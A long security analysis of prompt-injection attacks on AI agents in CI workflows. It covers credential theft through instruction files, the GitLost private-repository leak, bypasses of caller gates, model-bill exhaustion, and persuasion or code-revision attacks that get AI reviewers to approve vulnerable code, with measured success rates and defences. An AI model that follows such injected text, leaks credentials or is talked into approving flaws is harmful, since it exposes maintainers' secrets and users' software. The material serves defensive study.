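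The leak was possible because the workflow could read private repositories. An ordinary repository token works only on its own repository, so somebody must have given this workflow a broader credential. Teams have legitimate reasons to do this, for instance when an agent has to check whether a bug in one component comes from another. The trigger probably helped as well, because the event came from the automation that assigned the issue. A check on who caused the event would have examined that automation and not the stranger who wrote the text.

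Separating the writes didn't stop the attack, because it used only a write the maintainers had allowed, a comment on an issue. A write job can check that the comment is short enough, goes to the right place and contains no bad links, but it cannot detect that a paragraph came from a private file. Masking secrets doesn't help either, since a README usually contains no keys. The threat detector's leak category covers keys, tokens and passwords, so to catch this comment the detector would have had to identify it as the result of an injection.

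GitHub claims on its website that the product cuts off all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. It defines private data in its diagram as "secrets and credentials", which the sandbox does keep from the agent. But a private repository's contents are also private data, and in GitLost the agent got them through a tool it was supposed to use.

GitHub already had a protection for this situation, a lockdown mode described in its February 2026 documentation. It turns on automatically when a workflow in a public repository gives the GitHub tools a custom token through a designated setting. Lockdown prevents the token from accessing private repositories and shows the agent only items by people who can push code, but maintainers can override it. If lockdown had been active and worked as described, the agent couldn't have fetched the private file. According to Rojas, the October release also added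 enclaves intended to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

An agent that posts in public should be able to read only what is already public. This simple rule gives more certainty than any of these features. If a public answer depends on private code, a person should approve the comment. CaMeL's tags and policies could enforce the same rule.

### What falls outside the defaults

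Maintainers can weaken the design in their own configuration by turning off strict mode and giving the agent's job direct write permissions, which GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists as possible but "not recommended". A hijacked agent could then change the repository without a proposal, a threat check or a separate write job.

Custom jobs and steps are a less obvious gap, as InfoQ also points out. Suppose a project adds a job that sends the agent's summary to a chat channel with a shell command. If the job pastes the summary into the command, it recreates the flaw in GitHub's old `summary.yml` template, even if the agent itself is well protected. The compiler's scanners may detect the flaw, but the job doesn't go through the safe-output checks. GitHub tells maintainers to review custom steps and integrations separately.

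Extra tools need the same attention. A tool that sends messages through an outside service keeps its credential away from the agent, but the agent can still decide what to send. That gives an attacker a way to send data out without going through the staged writes. Each tool runs in its own container, and maintainers can choose which functions it offers, so they can often leave out the ones that send or change things.

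Even with a perfect configuration, the AI reviewer's judgement is still vulnerable to manipulation. The product's threat detector is the only automatic obstacle to an attacker who just wants a favourable review, and the three categories of threat it checks for don't include a wrong opinion about somebody else's code. GitHub doesn't allow these workflows to approve or merge pull requests, so a person still has to act on the review.

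### The vendors' own actions

Many projects use the actions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google directly. These actions start an agent inside a workflow the maintainer has written, and they leave more of the design to the maintainer. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the security company Wiz, compares them.

The table combines Wiz's list of default capabilities with information about the model keys from OpenAI's documentation and the attacks described earlier. Wiz ran some of its tests with models from 2025, and the vendors change their actions often, so a maintainer should check the installed version before relying on any row.

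| | `claude-code-action` | `codex-action` | `run-gemini-cli` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it by default | People and bots with write access | People and bots with write access | Anyone the workflow's trigger admits |
| Writing files | Yes | Within the workspace | Yes |
| Shell | Git commands only | In a sandbox | Limited |
| Pushing code | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Opening pull requests | With an MCP tool | No | Yes |
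| Where the model credential sits | In the agent's process, with later patches that keep it from shell commands and the file reader | In a proxy on the same machine, under another user account | In the agent's job, as a key or a cloud credential file |
| Project instruction file | `CLAUDE.md` | `AGENTS.md` | `GEMINI.md` |

Under these defaults, `codex-action` confines its agent the most and `run-gemini-cli` the least. The difference in caller gates matters most for issue automation. If a maintainer copies a triage workflow and only changes the action from Anthropic's to Google's, the workflow loses the gate that stops strangers from triggering the agent, without any warning. Wiz lists several other actions without a gate, including GitHub's `ai-inference` and Anthropic's security reviewer, `claude-code-security-review`.

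"Pushing code" describes what the action's tools can do, but the job's repository token still limits them. With `contents: read`, a push fails whatever tools the action offers. The `permissions` list is therefore the easiest way to even out the differences between the vendors.

The last row gives only a file name because which version of the file the agent loads depends largely on the maintainer's checkout step. Changing vendors doesn't prevent configuration-file injection, though it changes which file an attacker has to edit.

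None of the three actions splits the work into a job that reads and a job that writes. A maintainer can set up those two jobs with any of the actions, running the action only in the reading job.

### Gates that trust a name

RyotaK found that Anthropic's gate let every bot through. Wiz later found three ways outsiders can get in when maintainers themselves relax the gates of `claude-code-action` and `codex-action`.

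If the maintainer allows all bots, the gate again admits apps that strangers created. Allowing one particular bot was also risky because the gate recognised it by its name. If no app had that name, or its owner had deleted it, an attacker could register the name and get through the gate. Wiz compares this to buying an expired web domain to impersonate its former owner.

Some projects let only Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, trigger the agent. Nobody can take over that name, but an outsider can cause Dependabot to act on a pull request or issue that contains the outsider's text. GitHub then records Dependabot as the one that triggered the event, so the check passes and the agent runs. This makes Dependabot a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on someone else's behalf, and the agent can then become a second one.

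OpenAI responded by adding a setting that names individual bots and removing Dependabot from the bots it trusts. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that an allowed bot doesn't need write access. A clearer warning helps maintainers who read it but doesn't change existing workflows. Wiz found risky configurations in production workflows of projects with more than 200,000 GitHub stars in total.

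For actions without a gate, Wiz recommends a workflow condition that admits only comments by the project's owners, members and collaborators. This is much better than no check, but it tests the commenter's relationship to the project rather than their permissions. In a large organisation, a member may not have write access to the repository.

Wiz also tested how the agents handle credentials that aren't stored as GitHub secrets. Actions that log in to a cloud service often leave a credential file on the runner, and that file can give access to the company's infrastructure. In a triage workflow that used Google Cloud, Gemini refused to put the file's contents in an issue, but an issue with a harmless-looking request led it to print them in the public log. The file evidently didn't look like the kind of secret the models had learned to protect.

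In Wiz's test, Claude recognised the credentials and declined to repeat them, but only after reading the file that contained them. The workflow had a debugging option enabled that logged the full result of every tool call, so the credentials were already in the log. Wiz advises against using such options in public repositories, and against cloud logins in the same job as an agent.

### GitLab

GitLab, another code host, runs its agents on the GitLab Duo Agent Platform. Activity such as a new merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) or a mention in a comment can start them. Version 19.6 added a beta feature that runs agents on a schedule, for example to sort new issues every day.

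GitLab says each automation acts through its own service account with limited permissions, and the audit log separates its actions from those of people. A separate account is useful after an attack because maintainers can see what the agent did and revoke its access without locking anyone else out. It also avoids the common shortcut of running the agent on a maintainer's personal token. But the account's permissions apply to the agent as a whole, so if the agent can both read a stranger's comment and change an issue, a prompt injection in the comment can still cause the change.

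GitLab's *Agentic Engineering* says that merge requests opened by agents go through the same reviews, tests, scans and approval rules as any others. Comments and labels take effect without those checks, so the service account's permissions matter most for issue triage. GitLab also offers a set-up routine that lets an owner enable agents and add an automation in every project in a group at once. An owner who uses it should first check whether the group mixes public and private projects, because an account with access to both would recreate the conditions for GitLost.

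## How much does each defence stop in a live pipeline, and what does it cost?

The best measurements of these protections come from Isbarov and colleagues, who ran eleven attacks on live workflows, then repeated most of them with defences in place. They published the results in June 2026 and revised them in November.

### How GitInject works

The researchers' software, GitInject, creates a public repository for each run, adds a workflow and its secrets, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project, then GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and paid for the model calls themselves.

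The researchers tested five workflows from four providers. Two use Anthropic's `claude-code-action`, and the others use OpenAI's `codex-action`, Google's `run-gemini-cli` and Cline's command-line agent. The researchers kept the published settings except in Google's workflow, where they changed the trigger to `pull_request_target` so that pull requests from forks could access secrets.

Of the eleven attacks, five are meant to steal credentials, four to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, one to list the owner's private repositories, and one to run up the model bill. Not every attack fits every workflow, so 23 combinations were tested, with five runs per model. In 15 combinations, the attack worked on at least one model.

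For most attacks, GitInject determines the result from the repository's state, for example by checking whether a token appears in a comment. An injection that misleads the agent can't also make this check give a wrong result. GitInject used a model to grade the reviews only when measuring missed flaws.

### What simulations get wrong

Testing agents with simulated tools would be cheaper. To find out what such tests would miss, Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten attack tasks for AgentDojo and two similar simulators. They combined each task with five models and two assignments (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build). Of the 100 combinations, 69 could run in all three simulators and had a corresponding live result.

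Fourteen of the 69 attacks succeeded in the live pipeline. AgentDojo classed ten of those fourteen (71.4%) as safe, mainly because a simulated runner lacks things that a real one contains. For instance, a real checkout may leave a token on disk, but a simulated command line returns nothing when the agent looks for it, so the attack fails even if the model follows the injection.

The researchers built six of the ten tasks around things that exist only on a real runner, so 71.4% isn't a general error rate for simulators. The figure still affects how to read the results for CaMeL and its successors. Many of those results come from AgentDojo, which measures how well a design resists injected tool calls, but not which credentials a real job leaves within the agent's reach.

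Simulators can also report attacks that wouldn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test. A workflow that repairs failed builds would pass the message to Claude, which could then move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The workflow never started when the attack came from a fork, because GitHub then leaves empty a field that the workflow checks first. A simulator that didn't model this rule would have reported a serious vulnerability that outsiders can't exploit.

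### Pull-request text and instruction files

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model, leaving out the attack on the model bill.

| Model | Text of a pull request or issue | Instruction file on the branch |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| `claude-haiku-4-5` | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| `claude-opus-4-7` | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| `gpt-4o-mini` | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
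| `gpt-5` | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| `gpt-5.4` | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| `gemini-3-flash` | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but seven followed both attacks in instruction files. Only `claude-opus-4-7` and `gpt-5.4` resisted every attack in the table. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, since `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both attacks in instruction files.

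The difference is clearest in the theft of the Gemini API key. An instruction to retrieve the key failed in every run on all three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but worked in every run when it was in `GEMINI.md`.

On GitHub, each attack on a given model worked either in all five runs or in none. Because this could mean that the attacks depended on their exact wording, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of two attacks for each location. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, every paraphrase placed in the instruction file worked, and none placed in the description did. The researchers ran each paraphrase only once and only on this model.

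In GitInject, attacks through issue text succeeded in only one of six combinations, where Cline's agent, running on `gpt-4o-mini`, revealed the owner's private repositories. The failures show only that those particular attacks didn't work. Issues are still not safe to read, as Khan's attack on Cline's workflow showed.

The attack that runs up the owner's model bill worked in all four workflows tested, including on `claude-opus-4-7`. The attacker submits a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows and gets the agent to write a very long answer. Each pull request cost the owner about $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused, because it still had to read the text. A hundred of these pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111 and take 400 minutes of runner time, while the attacker would pay nothing.

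### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues also tried two attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing site whose repositories accept pull requests. One attack steals a token and the other hides a flaw from the reviewer. When launched from `CLAUDE.md`, both worked in all five runs on each platform.

Both attacks failed on GitHub and GitLab when placed in the pull request's description. On Hugging Face, the token theft worked in all five runs and the hidden flaw got through once. The researchers suspect that the agent there gives the description as much authority as the instruction file, but they didn't confirm this.

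The researchers wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves, using Claude Code, so the results don't measure the security of GitLab's own agent product. They do show that configuration-file injection isn't specific to GitHub.

### Eight configurations compared

To test the defences, the researchers ran nine of the eleven attacks against eight configurations, leaving out the two that use issues. They also gave each configuration five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

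| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| No stored repository token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four judgement attacks, theft of the Gemini key, model bill |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four judgement attacks, model bill |
| Markdown files deleted from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Both attacks in the description, model bill |
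| These three together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Judgement attack in the description, model bill |
| Author filter | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Nothing in this test |
| All three plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Nothing in this test |
| Advisory-only review | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything except automatic merging |

Keeping the repository token off the disk is the easiest choice, because changing one line stopped three attacks without losing any tasks. It doesn't protect the Gemini key, which the checkout step never handles.

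Restricting the tools stopped all four credential thefts but prevented an ordinary task that needed a command line. The restriction may still leave other ways to reach a credential, such as the file reader in Microsoft's test.

Deleting the Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file. Judging by what each defence stopped separately, combining this with the token setting should stop all but two of the nine attacks, and also restricting the tools would stop neither of those two. Restricted tools are still worthwhile, because an attacker can try other attacks, including ones that use instruction files in formats other than Markdown.

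None of the configurations splits the reviewer into separate jobs or puts the model key behind a proxy, so the test gives no success rate for privilege separation.

### The author filter's zero

The author filter is a caller gate that starts the agent only for pull requests from people on a trusted list. All nine attacks came from people outside that list, so the filter was bound to stop them. It would not stop an attack from an already merged instruction file or a trusted person's stolen account.

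The filter prevented one of the five ordinary tasks here from being completed, but it would prevent a far larger share in a project that gets most of its changes from strangers.

Isbarov and colleagues discuss human approval separately and don't give it a success rate. Whether it stops an attack depends entirely on whether the maintainer withholds approval, so a success rate would mostly measure how well the maintainer spots attacks, which this test didn't examine.

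### Why advisory-only review scores nine out of nine

With advisory-only permissions, the agent can review a change but can't merge it. This is valuable because it gives a person the chance to find what the agent missed. The defence looks useless in the scores partly because the researchers count a judgement attack as successful as soon as the review omits the flaw, before the limit on merging can have any effect.

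But the review is no more reliable than before. A maintainer who merges whatever the agent recommends gains little from having to click the merge button. The agent can still leak credentials in its comment.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of CodeRabbit's reviews, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. They mostly rejected reviews that were wrong or didn't fit the project's coding practices. This scepticism helps when an AI reviewer gives bad advice, but not when it fails to mention a problem.

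### How far to trust these numbers

With only five runs, the true success rate could be as high as 43.4% even if every run fails, and as low as 56.6% even if every run succeeds. The scores in the defence table count attacks the researchers chose, so they don't predict what share of real attacks a defence would stop.

All nine attacks worked without a defence, which means the researchers paired each one with a model vulnerable to it. The table therefore shows what a defence adds when the model fails. A project using `claude-opus-4-7` would start from a better position, since that model had resisted the instruction files. The study doesn't cover later models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and the vendors may have changed their actions since the researchers reported the flaws.

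The Claude and Codex reviewers ran under `pull_request`, so an outsider could repeat these attacks only on a project that had changed the trigger or supplied the model key in another way.

### Persuasion and code changes

Three other studies tested judgement manipulation on many more vulnerabilities and on newer models. Each reversed past security fixes and submitted the vulnerable code for review. *When AI Agrees Too Much* ran Claude Code in a local container and CodeRabbit on private GitHub repositories. *SEVRA-BENCH* used private servers running Gitea, another code host. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* used pull requests on GitHub and counted an approval as a successful attack only if an exploit still worked on the approved code.

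| Study | Reviewer | What the attacker revised | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Agrees Too Much* | Claude Code with Claude 4.5 models | Mainly the description | 17 of 17 |
| *When AI Agrees Too Much* | CodeRabbit | Description and comments | 15 of 16 |
| *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Title and description | 13 of 159 (8.2%) |
| *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks* | GPT-5.5 | Title and description | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
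| *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Code | 33 of 159 (20.8%) |
| *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks* | GPT-5.5 | Code | 25 of 159 (15.7%) |
| *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Code, description and replies | 70 of 159 (44.0%) |

Persuasion alone worked on nearly every vulnerability in the earlier study but on few in the later one, which used the same method. The later study allowed fewer attempts, but this can't explain the drop for Claude, because all 17 earlier successes came within the later study's limit. The newer model probably contributed to the drop. The later reviewers could also run the code, unlike the earlier ones, and requiring a working exploit made it harder for an attack to succeed.

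In the earlier study, fixed phrases claiming authority or correctness improved the attacker's result in only one of 264 tests, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated that test. Claims that a reviewer can't verify are more effective. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of vulnerable changes when the description falsely cited an earlier approval or a compatibility requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most resistant, but the test allowed only one attempt per attack.

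Changing the code works better against the newer reviewers, because fixing the reported problem can leave another vulnerability. In one case, the reviewer objected that a file server let users read files outside its public directory. The attacker added the requested check on file paths, and the reviewer approved the change. But the server still followed symbolic links, so users could reach private files through them.

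### The cost of a more suspicious reviewer

The simplest defence against persuasion is to remove the text that persuades. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, deleting the description, commit message and code comments made the reviewer reject 28 of the 32 changes it had accepted. It had accepted the other four even without persuasion. But deleting the text also removes honest explanations, and it can't stop an attacker who revises the code. *SEVRA-BENCH* recommends keeping the text but having the reviewer list the author's claims and check each one.

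Reviewers can also give attackers less feedback. When the attacker in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks* saw only the verdict, 19 code attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 33 when the reviewer also gave the location and an explanation. But honest contributors need that feedback too. The paper cites a test in which coding agents repaired 21% of rejected patches when given an explanation and only 8% when given the verdict alone.

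A third option is to pay for a more thorough review. The researchers tried five alternatives on the 33 code attacks that had succeeded against Sonnet 5.

| Reviewer | Attacks caught | Cost for all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, ordinary review | 0 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, a more expensive model, with the same instructions | 18 | $96 |
| Sonnet 5 with a static-analysis tool | 20 | $50 |
| Sonnet 5, rereading the whole change each round | 22 | $53 |
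| Sonnet 5, checking for the underlying cause | 23 | $52 |
| Sonnet 5 with a working exploit to run | 29 | $73 |

Checking for the underlying cause raised the cost from about $0.36 to $1.58 per pull request, which is affordable for most projects. Supplying a working exploit caught the most attacks, but a maintainer would already have to know about the vulnerability. In this test, none of the reviewers rejected any of the 33 genuine fixes for the same vulnerabilities.

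These results probably overstate the alternatives' advantage, because the researchers selected attacks that the ordinary reviewer had missed. When they reran those 33 attacks, 13 failed, even though the attacker could now also edit the description and reply to comments. The ordinary reviewer might therefore have caught some of the 33 on another run, at no more than its usual price.

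## Why do so many projects still run agents without these protections?

Maintainers can already build a fairly safe reviewer or issue summariser from published designs, or generate most of one with GitHub's own product, but few projects seem to have done either. Several older actions and templates have unsafe default settings, and maintainers have no widely recognised standard to check their workflows against.

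Three groups have counted the workflow files that use the vendors' actions.

| | Wang and colleagues, spring 2026 | Wiz, undated | Isbarov and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | Over 12,000 | About 30,300 |
| `codex-action` | 492 | Not given | About 2,200 |
| `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | Over 1,000 | About 1,600 |

The columns don't show how fast use has grown, because the groups searched in different ways. Wang and colleagues left out forked repositories, Isbarov and colleagues reported the number of files that GitHub's code search returned, and Wiz counted public workflows.

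Many of these files may be reasonably safe, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions check the caller by default. But none of the three actions separates reading from writing, and no group counted how many maintainers had added that separation themselves.

### Who uses GitHub Agentic Workflows?

GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing, so counting the projects that use it gives a rough minimum for how many have adopted that design. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,533 files generated by the product's compiler in 1,528 repositories, 365 of which had at least ten stars. The researchers found the files by searching GitHub for a sentence that the compiler puts in every file it generates, splitting the search by file size to keep each part below GitHub's limit of 1,000 results.

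The vendors' three actions appear in about 34,100 files, seven to eight times as many as GitHub's product does. Wang and colleagues found about 1.24 AI workflows per repository. At that rate, the 34,100 files would come from roughly 27,500 repositories, 18 times as many as use GitHub's product. This estimate is rough, and it compares established actions with a product that was still in preview. The histories that Khelifi and colleagues collected end on 4 August 2026, almost three months before the product's general release.

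Khelifi and colleagues also examined what maintainers tell these agents to do. They traced the generated files in the 365 repositories back to their Markdown sources and kept 1,248 source files after removing empty and non-English ones. Two researchers independently labelled the instructions in a random sample of 294 files. They agreed on 83.6% of their decisions, settled the rest by discussion and obtained usable labels for 288 files.

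Nearly all of these files describe a task, but only a quarter contain any safety instruction, and 27 (9.4%) address prompt injection. In one of the 27, Azure's developers tell the agent to treat issue and comment text as untrusted and never to follow arbitrary instructions in it.

The researchers labelled only the prose in these workflows, so the 9.4% doesn't measure how safe the workflows are. The permissions and limits are in the header, and the compiled workflow adds further protections. The researchers caution that a workflow without safety instructions may still have protections when it runs.

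Khelifi and colleagues advise maintainers to put firm limits in the header. A workflow for Microsoft's ASP.NET Core limits the agent to one comment in both its prose instructions and its header, and a hijacked agent could ignore the limit in the prose but not the one in the header.

Maintainers can also weaken the product's design through the header. Khelifi and colleagues reproduce a workflow from the `kubestellar/console` repository that adds labels when somebody assigns an issue to Copilot. It uses staged writes, limited to three labels, but also gives the agent's job the `issues: write` permission. The staged writes make this permission unnecessary, and the compiler's strict mode would reject it.

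A safe header may not stay safe. Khelifi and colleagues followed 43 projects with at least 120 days of history, and in the median project, 74.5% of the changes to these Markdown files touched the header. Many of these edits are harmless, such as a new schedule, but the header also contains the permissions and tools. A reviewer who checks the header carefully only when the project adopts the workflow would miss later changes.

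### Copied examples

Maintainers often start from somebody else's workflow, and there is strong evidence that this spreads flaws. Wang and colleagues' scanner flagged 519 workflows, of which 93 (18%) still contained GitHub's old `summary.yml` template. When the researchers reported flaws, they received responses in 26 cases, seven of which involved a file still called `summary.yml`. All seven were in projects with fewer than 400 stars, whose maintainers probably trusted an official template more than their own knowledge of shell quoting.

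Vendors' published examples also leave out protections that are easy to add. Isbarov and colleagues tested five GitHub workflows from these examples. Four left the repository token on the runner's disk, and only Google's turned this off. Turning it off takes one line and caused no ordinary tasks to fail in their defence test, so lost features and lack of time are not good explanations for omitting it. A vendor that added the line would protect everyone who copied the example afterwards, but not those who had already copied it.

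Instead of copying a workflow, a project can use GitHub Agentic Workflows to generate one from a Markdown file in another repository. Of the 365 projects, 108 did so for at least one workflow. A correction to the shared file can then reach every project that uses it, but only after each project recompiles.

Sharing a file this way also creates a new dependency. Someone who changes the shared file could give the agent more tools or looser instructions in every project that later recompiles. Khelifi and colleagues advise maintainers to pin the version they use and review changes before recompiling, as with any other outside code. These steps delay fixes but make a project harder to attack through the shared file.

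### Missing gates and open gates

Some projects are exposed because their action doesn't restrict who can trigger it, and others because a maintainer relaxed that restriction. Wang and colleagues' confirmed cases show which cause is more common.

| Action | Caller gate at the time of the study | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| `ai-inference` | None | 393 |
| `run-gemini-cli` | None | 31 |
| `claude-code-base-action` | None | 20 |
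| `codex-action` | Write access required by default | 14 |
| `claude-code-action` | Write access required by default | 13 |
| All others | Varies | 25 |

At least 444 of the 496 cases (90%) involve an action with no gate. Only 27 (5%) involve the two actions that have one, so convenience settings that let outsiders in explain few of the cases.

Those 27 cases still matter because they involve agents that can use tools. One was in nnU-Net, a popular program for analysing medical images, and another was in XTuner, a toolkit for training language models. Both projects fixed their workflows, and both flaws received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

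Maintainers have a good reason to lift the limits on who can trigger an agent, since those limits shut out most people who report bugs. OpenAI and Anthropic both lifted them in workflows they wrote for issues. It is hard to expect other projects to keep the limits for this job if the companies that built them can't.

Author filters, approval rules and the default settings of GitHub's product all make first-time contributors wait for a volunteer. These contributors might benefit most from a quick automated answer.

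The wish to help newcomers doesn't explain these agents' other permissions. In the version of Anthropic's triage example that Isbarov and colleagues tested, anyone could start the agent, and its tools were unrestricted. Strangers have to be able to start an agent that labels issues, but it can do that job without a command line. Projects could therefore keep the service for newcomers and still remove most of the danger by limiting the agent's tools and credentials.

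### Who should configure the protections?

Vendors' products and documentation suggest an argument for leaving these choices to maintainers, though no vendor seems to have published one in full. Only the maintainers know whether a repository is public, which secrets it holds and whom they trust. They also write the `permissions` list, which an action's developer can't set for them. A default strict enough for a public project could get in the way at a company where only employees can open issues. Anthropic accordingly warns maintainers about opening the gate but leaves the choice to them.

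Wang and colleagues argue that relying on maintainers to add guards is fragile. They counted about six times as many workflows protected by an action's built-in gate as by a check the maintainers wrote.

They want developers of actions to do three things:

- build in a caller gate that maintainers must deliberately open
- give trusted instructions and untrusted text separate input fields
- return restricted values, such as labels from a fixed list, where possible.

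Google corrected its triage example, and when Wang and colleagues asked for safer defaults, it added the concern to its security guidelines. Unlike the guidelines, a default gate would also protect maintainers who don't read or follow them.

The researchers have the better argument on caller gates, because maintainers can still open a gate that is closed by default. The vendors' argument is stronger for permissions and credentials, which depend on the project. Separate input fields would make workflows easier to check but wouldn't prevent prompt injection.

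Responsibility is also split between several parties, so each can easily leave a problem to the others. With configuration-file injection, for example, the maintainer can check out the base branch, the action's developer can stop loading instruction files from a stranger's branch, and the model's developer can train the model to resist injected instructions. Any one of these measures might stop an attack, so each party can reasonably rely on the other two.

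But this split doesn't explain most of the confirmed cases, which involve `ai-inference`. GitHub develops that action, runs the platform and published the `summary.yml` template, so it could have added a gate to the action without waiting for anyone else.

### Unanswered reports and limited time

Many maintainers may not know their workflow has a flaw, but telling them often isn't enough. Maintainers had left nearly a third of the confirmed cases unfixed after earlier reports, yet those who answered Wang and colleagues nearly always accepted the report or fixed the flaw. This suggests that the main difficulty is getting maintainers' attention, although those who disagreed may not have replied.

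There is often no private way to contact a project's maintainers about a security problem, and this was true before AI agents. *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2023) examined about 173,000 popular projects and found a security policy in only 7%.

Projects can be slow to fix a flaw even after someone reports it. GitHub Security Lab emailed the maintainers of PraisonAI, an AI agent framework, on 11 August 2025 about a flaw in their workflow for `claude-code-action`. The workflow pasted an issue's title and body into a shell script, a mistake with a well-known fix. The maintainers fixed it on 16 December, more than four months later.

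Fixes released without a public advisory could also leave projects exposed, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Wang and colleagues' list of 26 cases, two had CVE numbers and seven were waiting for one. An advisory about an action can name the affected versions, so maintainers can check whether they use one of them. A copied workflow has no version number and no link to the original, so its maintainers would have to read the advisory and recognise their own file. An advisory for `summary.yml` would probably have reached only some of the 93 projects with the old template.

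Lack of time is a plausible cause, though none of these studies asked maintainers why they left workflows unprotected. In *Developers' Perception of GitHub Actions* (2023), a survey of 90 people who develop or use actions, about 61% found GitHub's YAML workflow files difficult and error-prone to write. Splitting a review agent into four jobs takes much more YAML than running it in one.

GitHub's product replaces much of the YAML with plain English, but the English also takes time to check. The median file in Khelifi and colleagues' collection contains 557 words of instructions and scores as "difficult" on a standard readability formula. The formula was designed for ordinary prose, and many of the files include code, so the score may exaggerate the difficulty.

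Companies are also short of reviewers. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* cites a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders. Of these, 40% said their biggest software security challenge was the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review. A team with such a backlog has a strong reason to install an AI reviewer but little time to secure it.

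### What scanners can find

A scanner can save maintainers some of this work by checking workflow files automatically. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine free scanners, including zizmor and poutine. The researchers grouped the scanners' 83 rules into ten common weaknesses and ran the scanners on 2,722 workflows from companies such as Microsoft and Google. No scanner covered all ten weaknesses, and scanners that checked for the same weakness could differ greatly in accuracy. The researchers recommend combining several scanners.

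The tested versions date from the first half of 2025, before the attacks on CI agents described above, so the comparison doesn't show how well today's zizmor or poutine would catch prompt injection. General scanners are still useful for an AI workflow because they can find excessive permissions and actions that aren't pinned to a fixed version. These faults increase the damage a hijacked agent can do.

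Some developers have written rules specifically for AI actions. Aikido published its rules for the open-source scanner Opengrep along with PromptPwnd. The *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule* from sisaku-security finds steps that use a known AI action and checks their prompt fields for text a stranger can write. It treats an issue's number as safe because a stranger can't put words in it, so a workflow that passes Claude only the number would produce no warning, even though the agent would still read the issue.

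False alarms are a bigger obstacle than running time. Wang and colleagues' scanner checked all 13,392 workflows in just over 12 minutes. A simpler prompt-injection scanner, which they ran on the same files, produced 2,079 alerts but found only 78 of the 496 confirmed cases, or about 27 alerts for each case it found. GitHub's CodeQL did slightly better, with 1,486 alerts for 76 cases, after the researchers told it which fields contain prompts. A few of the other alerts were also real, but a volunteer who must read 20 or 30 alerts to find one flaw may well turn the scanner off.

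GitHub has offered a preview of code scanning for AI applications since October 2026. Its findings are advisory, and it skips pull requests from forks. Skipping forks matters less for workflow files than for other code, because maintainers usually add workflow files themselves. Anyone with write access can also run GitHub's Standard AI Scan on the default branch, according to Help Net Security. That scan has a time limit and examines only selected files and functions, so it may not check the workflow that starts the agent.

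A scanner also can't detect whether the maintainers took a risk on purpose. It can report that a workflow lets anyone start its agent, but a public issue labeller needs that setting. Someone has to look at the agent's tools, credentials and output together to judge whether the workflow is safe.

### Guidance from standards bodies

There seems to be no agreed standard in common use that scanners and maintainers could check CI agents against. Wang and colleagues, Isbarov and colleagues, and Khelifi and colleagues studied such agents in 2026, and none of them cites a security standard for these agents published by a government, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) or OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities.

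The most relevant guidance covers only part of the problem. OpenSSF published advice in 2024 on attacks against GitHub workflows, and Wang and colleagues group this advice with other guidance on conventional workflows. It helps with unsafe triggers and script injection, but agents can be attacked in other ways too. The article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains prompt injection in general but not how to divide a pipeline into jobs.

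Maintainers have to rely mainly on companies for advice on both. Microsoft's report applies Meta's Rule of Two to CI, and GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI document the security settings of their own products. This advice is useful, but it doesn't give maintainers a common list of requirements for comparing actions. Such a list could begin with a closed caller gate, no stored repository token, and separate jobs for reading and writing.

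Even organisations that specialise in security advice can miss these flaws. One of the exposed workflows that Wang and colleagues reported belonged to OWASP's guide to testing mobile apps. The workflow passed text from issues and pull requests to `ai-inference` and used the model's answer in a later script. OWASP fixed it after the report.
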